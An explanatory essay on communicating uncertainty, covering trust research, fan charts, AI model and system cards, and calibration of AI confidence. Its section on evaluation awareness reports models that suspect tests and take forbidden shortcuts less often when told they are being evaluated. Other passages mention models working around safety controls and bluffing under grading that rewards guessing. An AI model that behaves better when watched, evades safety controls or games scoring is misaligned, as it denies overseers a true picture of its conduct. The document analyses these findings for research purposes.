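Experts often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Some people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed, on its own. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Both additions made the figure seem less certain. The range hardly affected trust in the figure or its source, while the sentence reduced it slightly more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in several countries and again found that a range did little damage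 to trust.

A vague admission of uncertainty may reduce trust more than a numerical range does, because readers have to guess how wrong the figure could be. Readers can tell from "between 1.48 and 1.56 million" that the statisticians know roughly how accurate they are, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could describe an error of almost any size.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that reports of disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, whereas error ranges usually had neutral or positive ones. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider et al., 2021), people who were told that the evidence for wearing eye protection was of low quality trusted the information less than people who were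 told nothing about its quality. This may have been the right response, since people who learn that the evidence for a claim is weak should believe it less.

These surveys measured trust right after people read the statement, before they could learn whether the figure was wrong. Players in Joslyn and LeClerc's road-salting game saw when the forecasts were wrong, and those who received uncertainty estimates trusted the forecasts more. If the temperature turns out to be 31°F, an agency that forecast 35°F looks mistaken, but one that gave a 16% chance of freezing does not. Admitting uncertainty may therefore reduce trust a little at first and protect it later, which would benefit people who publish many forecasts more than those who publish one.

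A visible record also changes how people judge confidence. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) reports two experiments in which people chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. It argues that people believe confident advisers when they know nothing else about them because they assume confidence is a sign of being right. Once participants had evidence of how well each witness's confidence matched her accuracy, they relied on that match rather than on confidence alone, and found a witness who was sure only of the things she got right more credible than one who was sure of everything.

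This seems to conflict with Jørgensen's software professionals, who overwhelmingly preferred the developer with narrower, less reliable ranges. But the two developers' records differed by only one hit, and the professionals had to work out what that implied. They may also have preferred narrow ranges because these are easier to plan with. An organisation that wants readers to favour people who state their uncertainty honestly could do the calculation for them, for example by printing "this team's 90% ranges have contained the result 58% of the time" next to each new estimate.

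### When disclosure makes advice worse

The best-known evidence that openness can backfire concerns conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more if it was high suggested about $20. When estimators knew about the second incentive, advisers with that incentive suggested about $24.

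The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates became less accurate, and the advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to counter the discount they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. An estimator who knows that an adviser wants a high number still doesn't know whether to subtract $2 or $10.

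Disclosure can still help if it changes what advisers do before they give advice. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The people in the coin experiment did not have that choice.

A conflict of interest is only partly like uncertainty. It gives the adviser a reason to mislead and biases the advice in a known direction by an unknown amount. A good statement of uncertainty gives the size of the likely error, so the reader doesn't have to guess how much to discount the estimate. A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule also gains nothing by exaggerating after stating a probability.

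The analogy is closer when authors benefit from readers' confidence and the disclosure protects them from blame. Published warnings help protect a company's forecasts from lawsuits, so its managers might make those forecasts more optimistic. A researcher might similarly write a bolder abstract after listing the study's weaknesses at the end. The coin experiment does not show that either happens, but it gives editors and regulators who require a warning a reason to check whether the main claim becomes stronger, as well as whether the warning is there.

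### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published its forecasts as fan charts since February 1996. Bands of colour spread out from the latest figures for inflation. The Bank draws them so that actual inflation should fall in the darkest band 30% of the time and somewhere in the fan 90% of the time. For most of their history, the width and tilt of the fans combined past forecast errors with the judgement of the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates. If the Committee thought inflation was more likely to be unexpectedly high than unexpectedly low, it could stretch the fan upwards.

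After inflation rose far above the Bank's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. His April 2024 report recommended abolishing the charts and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. According to Aikman and Barwell in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists, he argued that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and received "little attention from the public".

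The economists were divided. Charles Goodhart thought that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of possibilities would be even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Aikman pointed out that anyone could check over the years whether inflation fell inside the chart's bands as often as it should, and that it was not clear how to check scenarios this way. One economist, whom the editors do not name, doubted that the format mattered. This economist thought the Committee had misjudged the economy and would have made the same decisions with any kind of chart.

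The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but it has not abolished the fan charts. In October 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep them "for now" and base them only on past errors, and that the Committee would describe the balance of risks in words. In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had asked and published three scenarios without a central forecast, as Committee member Taylor noted in his speech *Central reservations* (2026).

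Readers of three scenarios with no probabilities may assume that all three are about equally likely. In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank staff (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) later compared the April scenarios with the inflation that British firms expected. The best match gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to the middle scenario, a third to the one with the highest energy prices, and almost none to the mildest. They stress that policymakers might weigh the scenarios differently. But the exercise needed a probability distribution to show how well the scenarios covered the risks, so scenarios and probability distributions work better together.

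The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) uses both. In its central forecast, inflation is 4.0% at the end of 2027. It is 5.5% in a scenario where energy prices rise sharply again, and 3.6% in one where people and businesses spend less. The Bank also gives illustrative paths for interest rates, which are higher in the first scenario and eventually lower in the second. These paths connect the uncertainty to a choice, which a fan chart alone doesn't do.

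The fans still show how far off the Bank's forecasts have typically been. Their width comes from errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, so it would be almost the same if energy prices were calm. The fan is therefore somewhat like boilerplate, but it also gives readers a useful base rate they can check. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank's fans were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for economic growth.

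The fans no longer include the Committee's judgement, so nobody can use them to score it. The Committee could make its judgement checkable again by giving probabilities for a few events that matter to its decisions, such as inflation being above 5% at the end of 2027. Its members would probably disagree about the numbers, but the Bank could publish each member's probability, as it already does with their individual views on interest rates.

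## Model cards and system cards

Readers of the Bank of England's forecasts can compare them with inflation once the figures come out, but someone choosing an AI model has to decide before using it and often relies on what its developer has written. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record, the model card, with every model they release. Before then, people had often learned of a model's errors by being harmed by them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

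### From two pages to two hundred

The proposed card has nine sections, including several where developers would state their doubts. Developers should list uses the model is not meant for, give error ranges for their test results, and break those results down by groups such as age and sex. If they know that something affects performance but have not tested it, they should explain why not. If they cannot determine what harm the model might do, they should note that they considered the risks but that these "remain unknown".

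One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for anyone else. They also noted that their test photographs had no labels for skin type, which earlier research had linked to errors.

A developer can list many of the ways a smile detector might fail because it does one job, but a general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for that. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance for model cards predates such models and focuses on traditional ways of testing. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the idea of a system card because risk depends on the data, the model and the product together.

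Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Its summary takes up four pages, whereas Mitchell and colleagues suggested at most two for a whole card. Anthropic describes tests in seven areas, including cybersecurity and the handling of harmful requests. It also rates the risks itself, so the card records some of the reasoning behind the release. This format suits outside researchers better than the product designers and ordinary users whom Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind.

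### How often developers fill in the limitations

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, lets anyone publish a model without a card or with most of the card blank. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (about 43%) had a card in October 2022. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many of the cards included each section.

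| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to describe how they had built a model than what was wrong with it, and the share of cards with a limitations section was falling. Liang and colleagues interpret the decline as growing reluctance to discuss limitations, but it could also reflect an influx of hobbyists who never thought about them.

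Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Such tools can also track a model's carbon emissions, so the emissions figure in this standard text may still be informative.

Other automatic text is only a placeholder, such as "More information needed", which a program that looks for headings can mistake for a completed section. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed these placeholders before counting in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper on open-source software. Of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024, only 2.2% had documented risks or limitations, and 15.9% had a documented evaluation. The 17.4% in the earlier study covers only models that had a card. As a share of all models, it is about 7.5%, still more than three times the 2.2% found later. Placeholders may explain some of the difference,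 but the mix of models had probably changed as well.

Chakraborti and colleagues then looked more closely at 7,092 open-source models with fuller records. Models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having documented risks. Testing may reveal problems worth reporting, or conscientious developers may do both. The researchers found no sign that developers of medical or financial models documented risks more often than others, although hidden weaknesses in those models could do serious harm.

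More accurate models were less likely to have documentation of their risks. The researchers examined 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard that ranked language models by their average score on six tests of subjects such as school science and mathematics. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having risk documentation, after adjustment for the model's size, the developer's team and other characteristics. Since 8.7% of these models had such documentation, this is roughly the difference between 9% and 4%.

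Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competing on performance alone makes developers less accountable. But only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, so the estimate is based on few cases. Some high scorers may also have been slightly modified versions of other models, with developers who relied on the original model's card to describe the limitations.

Popular models have fuller cards, but apparently not much fuller than they used to be. For *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards for popular models on four websites in April 2025. Of these, 38 (42%) mentioned limitations and 13 (14%) mentioned risks. The share mentioning limitations is close to the 39% for the most downloaded models in 2022, although the samples come from different sites.

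Counting sections can also overstate how much developers disclose, because some sections contain very little. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded the content of 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Information was also harder to find and compare because the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

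Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned about 80% of the available points, while documentation from most other developers earned less than 60%. The largest gap was in coverage of deceptive behaviour, where the documentation for the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Some of this gap may be harmless, because the sample included vision models, and a model that labels photographs has little opportunity to deceive. The grades measure how complete the documentation is, not whether it is true, so a developer could earn more points by adding detailed but false claims.

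### What the limitations contain

One developer in Liang and colleagues' collection warned that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of every model. Another warned that a summarising model may ignore the end of any text longer than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone with a long report can act on the second warning by splitting the report up.

Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12% of limitations sections across all cards. Developers of popular models have more users to protect, and perhaps more reason to protect themselves. A disclaimer can do both, as can the risk factors that companies disclose. A statement that a model is not a diagnostic tool may stop a clinic from misusing it, but users can't tell from "not intended for production" what would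 go wrong.

The same tests for ritual apply to limitations published by larger developers. OpenAI's example in the table comes from a research post, not a system card. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use.

| Limitation | Would it change if the facts did? | What a reader could do |
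|---|---|---|
| Google's smile detector: the test photographs had no labels for skin type (Mitchell and colleagues) | Yes, labels would make it false | Test the model on photographs of the intended users |
| Jigsaw's filter for abusive comments: the tests used a small set of artificial comments (Mitchell and colleagues) | Yes, broader tests would make it false | Try the filter on real comments first |
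| Claude Fable 5.1: output quality varies by language (Anthropic) | No, it fits almost any multilingual model | Very little without knowing which languages are weak |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: a test of influence campaigns was inconclusive, partly because its targets were simulated (Anthropic) | Yes, a test on people would remove this reason | Treat the risk as unresolved |
| OpenAI's agents: success rates were lower in safety tests than in comparable real use (Hsu and Arnesen) | Yes, equal rates would make it false | Avoid reading a test score as the rate in real use |

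Most of these statements are specific, but even a specific limitation may not affect the decision to release a model. In the test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models, and because simulated people may not react as real ones do. Both reasons are sound, but if a developer treats an inconclusive result as a pass, uncertainty makes release more likely. By contrast, NASA postponed a shuttle launch in February 2009 when its engineers lacked a conclusive answer about the shuttle's valves.

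Elsewhere in the card, uncertainty did change a stated conclusion. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The company still released the model, which may have been reasonable at either level of risk. The card's summary gives no probability for either rating, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

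The thresholds can be just as hard to determine. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a biology exercise in Anthropic's next card, for a model released that November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No participant's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Mowshowitz agrees that these results did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but he asks what number would have crossed it, because without one, readers cannot tell how close the model came.

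Each developer also decides which subjects to cover, and readers may be unable to tell why one is missing. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models from 2025. xAI focused on refusals and resistance to manipulation, while Meta emphasised its model's environmental footprint and safeguards. Google included sections on training data and sustainability. OpenAI's safety tests were the most extensive, and Anthropic gave the most detail on how its model behaved as part of a larger system.

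### When a model suspects a test

Developers base much of a system card on tests, which are less reliable if models recognise them and behave differently. Anthropic declared this limitation for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's report on the release, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

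A model can also treat a situation as a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examined its internal activity too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These results are compatible with the British figure of 96%, which counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not that affected what it did.

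By that test, these statements are not boilerplate, since the figures differ from one model to the next. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model cheats on 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it cheat on only 0.4% of tasks. If suspicion has no effect, they will see the true 10%. A reader who knows only how often the model is suspicious cannot tell which is the case. Testers would also have only about 20 unsuspecting cases in every 500 for comparison.

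One way to estimate the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, did this with a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. Still, it suggests that ordinary safety tests could make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is.

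Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction, with OpenAI's models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. This may help explain the result of the other experiment, where the added sentence mentioned a test of behaviour and so revealed much of the test's purpose.

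A reader who sees only "harder to predict" therefore doesn't know whether to trust a good test result less or a bad one more. Anthropic had already reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voiced awareness of tests significantly more than earlier models had. Readers may stop noticing a warning that appears in every card, even if the problem is growing. A developer could make the warning more useful by running each test with and without a sentence that reveals its purpose, reporting both results, and stating in advance how large a difference would lead it to distrust them.

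### Do cards change what users do?

Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models whose existing cards had at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that did not get a new card.

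They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With only 42 models, a few unusual ones could have produced the difference. The download test is not mentioned in the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*.

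Downloads measure a model's popularity, so even a clear rise would not show that people were making better choices. Suppose 1,000 people download a model each week and it is unsuitable for 200 of them. If an honest limitations section led 150 of those 200 people not to download the model, downloads would fall by 15% even though choices had improved. A card with clearer instructions and no limitations might raise downloads by 29% by attracting both suitable and unsuitable users. The new cards in the experiment also combined several kinds of information, so the result can't show whether anyone responded to the limitations.

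*Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) came closer to measuring whether documentation helps people spot problems. A datasheet describes a dataset much as a model card describes a model. Boyd gave machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it. Those who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The study was small, however, and noticing a problem is only one step towards a better decision.

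Researchers could test the remaining steps with an experiment similar to the road-salting game. They could ask people to choose between two models for a task, where the model with the higher overall score has a weakness that matters for that task. Some participants would see a card with a specific limitation, some a card with a generic disclaimer, and some only the scores. Researchers could then compare how often each group chose the more suitable model to see whether stating the limitation helped. They could also add tasks where the weakness is irrelevant, to see whether the warning discourages people from choosing a good model.

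Cards could also help the developers who write them. The first version of the filter for abusive comments performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which some users had already noticed. A later version treated such comments more fairly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that teams might find and fix some of these biases earlier if they had to report results for each group whenever they released a model. This is plausible, since developers have to run the tests before they can fill in a table of results.

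### Developers marking their own work

A developer that writes its own card chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides how to describe the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and that a standard format was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near future. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

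Anthropic ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests "someone built". Outside evaluators contribute to the cards, but not always independently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted a summary of its findings for the Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it.

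Publishing a card at least lets other people find its weak points. Mowshowitz and cheema both published detailed criticisms of the Mythos 5.2 card within three days of the model's release. They could question the missing threshold and estimate because Anthropic had reported the surrounding results. As with research papers, openness can put a developer at a disadvantage, since developers that publish less are harder to criticize.

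Public cards also leave a record of corrections. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected several labels and revised its description of one safeguard. The dated lists of changes let readers see that the earlier versions were wrong. Many developers do not keep their documents current. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update a model's documentation to match major changes to the model.

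Self-assessment matters more when no one else can repeat the work. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, and peralice needed only a few days and some money to test how Fable 5.2 responded to one added sentence. But outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, because only Anthropic has the records. The company reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and readers have to trust both the count and the company's judgment of what to include in it. Because the figure is specific, an auditor or court that later obtains the records could check it against them.

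## AI systems that state their own confidence

A system card describes how a model tends to fail, but users also want to know whether a particular answer is right. Many AI systems can state their confidence in each answer, in words or as a percentage. This helps if their confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if users rely more on the confident answers.

### Five ways to signal doubt

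In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. An AI product could have signalled doubt about the birthday in five ways.

The simplest way for an AI system to state uncertainty is a fixed disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes". The company writes it once and shows it with every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

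The model can also write a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be in June". It produces hedges the same way as the rest of its text, by following patterns learned in training. A hedge may reflect how likely the answer is to be right, but nothing guarantees this.

A stated percentage, such as "80% confident", is also text the model generates, usually because a user or developer asked for it. Researchers can score a percentage directly, unlike a hedge.

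A model can also refuse to answer by writing "I don't know". Developers can train it to do so or have their software withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Models also refuse requests that seem dangerous, and the user can't tell from such a refusal whether the model could have answered correctly.

Finally, before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Users rarely see these probabilities, which describe what the model is likely to write. That may differ from what is likely to be true. For example, if a model could word the same correct answer in five ways, each wording might have a low probability.

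### Comparing stated and internal confidence

Researchers therefore need a way to turn the internal probabilities into a confidence in the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two methods. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If C has a probability of 45% and the other three have 15% each, the total is 90%, so the model's confidence in C is 50%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the rescaled probability of "true" as its confidence. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right.

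To test whether a model's stated and internal confidence agree, researchers ask it many questions with known answers and record both figures. They also need to compare the figures with the share of answers the model gets right, because the two can agree and still be inaccurate. For example, if a model gets 60% of answers right, stated and internal confidence of 90% are both too high. If it states 90% but has an internal confidence of 60%, the internal figure is the better guide.

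Researchers therefore also compare stated confidence with whether the answers were correct, usually in two ways. To calculate calibration error, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Discrimination is roughly what forecasters call resolution.

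Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made both comparisons on a small language model that they had trained by rewarding only correct answers. The model got 63% of the questions right. Its stated confidence had a discrimination score of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and a calibration error of 0.37. It would have got the same scores by claiming 100% confidence every time. The average probability it assigned to the tokens in its answers was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.72.

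The internal numbers were still far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is almost certain which words come next when it writes the answer down. An operator could use such numbers to decide which answers to check first, but not to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

### Why a model learns to bluff

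Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to the two main stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

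A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". In the second stage, developers train it to be more useful and judge their progress with tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know".

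Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 test questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it will average 69 points (57 + 12) and 31 errors. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it will average 57 points and three errors. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard will prefer a model that answers everything. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

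Their remedy is to penalise errors and to announce the penalty. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3. A model with a 90% chance of being right expects 0.6 points from answering. At 75% it expects exactly 0, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6.

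On the 100-question test, both models now score 57 − 3 × 3 = 48 points on the 60 easy questions, and guessing on the hard ones adds 12 − 3 × 28 = −72. The model that declines the hard questions therefore finishes with 48 points, and the one that guesses finishes with −24.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do, as in the cost-loss rule for buying protection. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, while a wrong drug dose may kill someone. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions so that one model can adapt to different situations. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises, without asking it for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues also want mainstream tests to adopt these penalties, since a separate test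 for hallucinations has little influence if all the famous ones reward guessing.

The arithmetic is correct, but the paper doesn't measure how much bluffing this kind of grading causes. Damani and colleagues provide some evidence. They trained a model by rewarding only correct answers, and its calibration error on six tests from other subjects rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On the questions it had trained on, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model was still extremely confident but got many more answers right.

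Even with better tests, models would still have some reason to bluff, because developers also train them on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward by inventing a plausible answer than by admitting ignorance. Jørgensen's software professionals similarly preferred narrow ranges.

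*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model must hallucinate on at least one input. But the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, so it doesn't show how often a model could avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer.

Models now seem to score higher on at least one prominent ranking if they hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, and attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. A model can hallucinate less by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and only the second would show that it had become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

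### Rewarding accurate percentages

Developers can also reward the stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues had their model give an answer and a confidence *q*. They gave it one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of *q* in either case. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. Claiming 100% lowers this to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

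The model might instead try to avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. That earns 0, which is less than its best answer would earn on average. Not every proper scoring rule prevents this strategy. A common alternative sets the penalty to the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

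Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions, each accompanied by several paragraphs of text. They had removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answers, so the model often lacked relevant facts. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar tests covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Correct, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Correct, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
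|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first stage | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model that rates each answer | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. On new subjects, the error was less than half what it was with the ordinary reward, but it still averaged 21 percentage points, which is large. The Brier score on the new subjects was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. With the ordinary reward, the score was 0.46, so users would have been better off ignoring that model's stated confidence.

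The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated current products are. The comparison between rewards is more informative because all the versions started from the same model.

Later work applies the Brier score to different quantities. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the score to the probabilities the model gives to each confidence figure it could write, and proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the model always writes the figure closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

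All these methods need training questions with known answers. Developers can easily collect trivia questions, but nobody can judge a model's advice on whether to merge two companies until years later, if at all. If calibration carries over poorly to new subjects, it may therefore be worst on the questions where users most need a confidence figure.

### Confidence during long tasks

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running programs, searching the web or editing files. It is less obvious what an agent's confidence should refer to, because more than one next step can be correct. An agent repairing software, for example, might start by reading the code or by running the tests. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore has the agent estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.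 The agent writes this estimate as a number from 0 to 100 with every action.

Scoring these numbers is also harder than scoring answers to trivia questions. The paper warns that pooling all the steps mixes real foresight with the effects of a task's length and difficulty. If hard tasks take more steps, for instance, an agent that lowered its confidence slightly at each step would appear to foresee failures, even if it could not tell which of two equally long tasks would fail.

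*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents were badly overconfident on long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about 34 points too high. At both points, the calibration error was almost exactly the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which means the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level.

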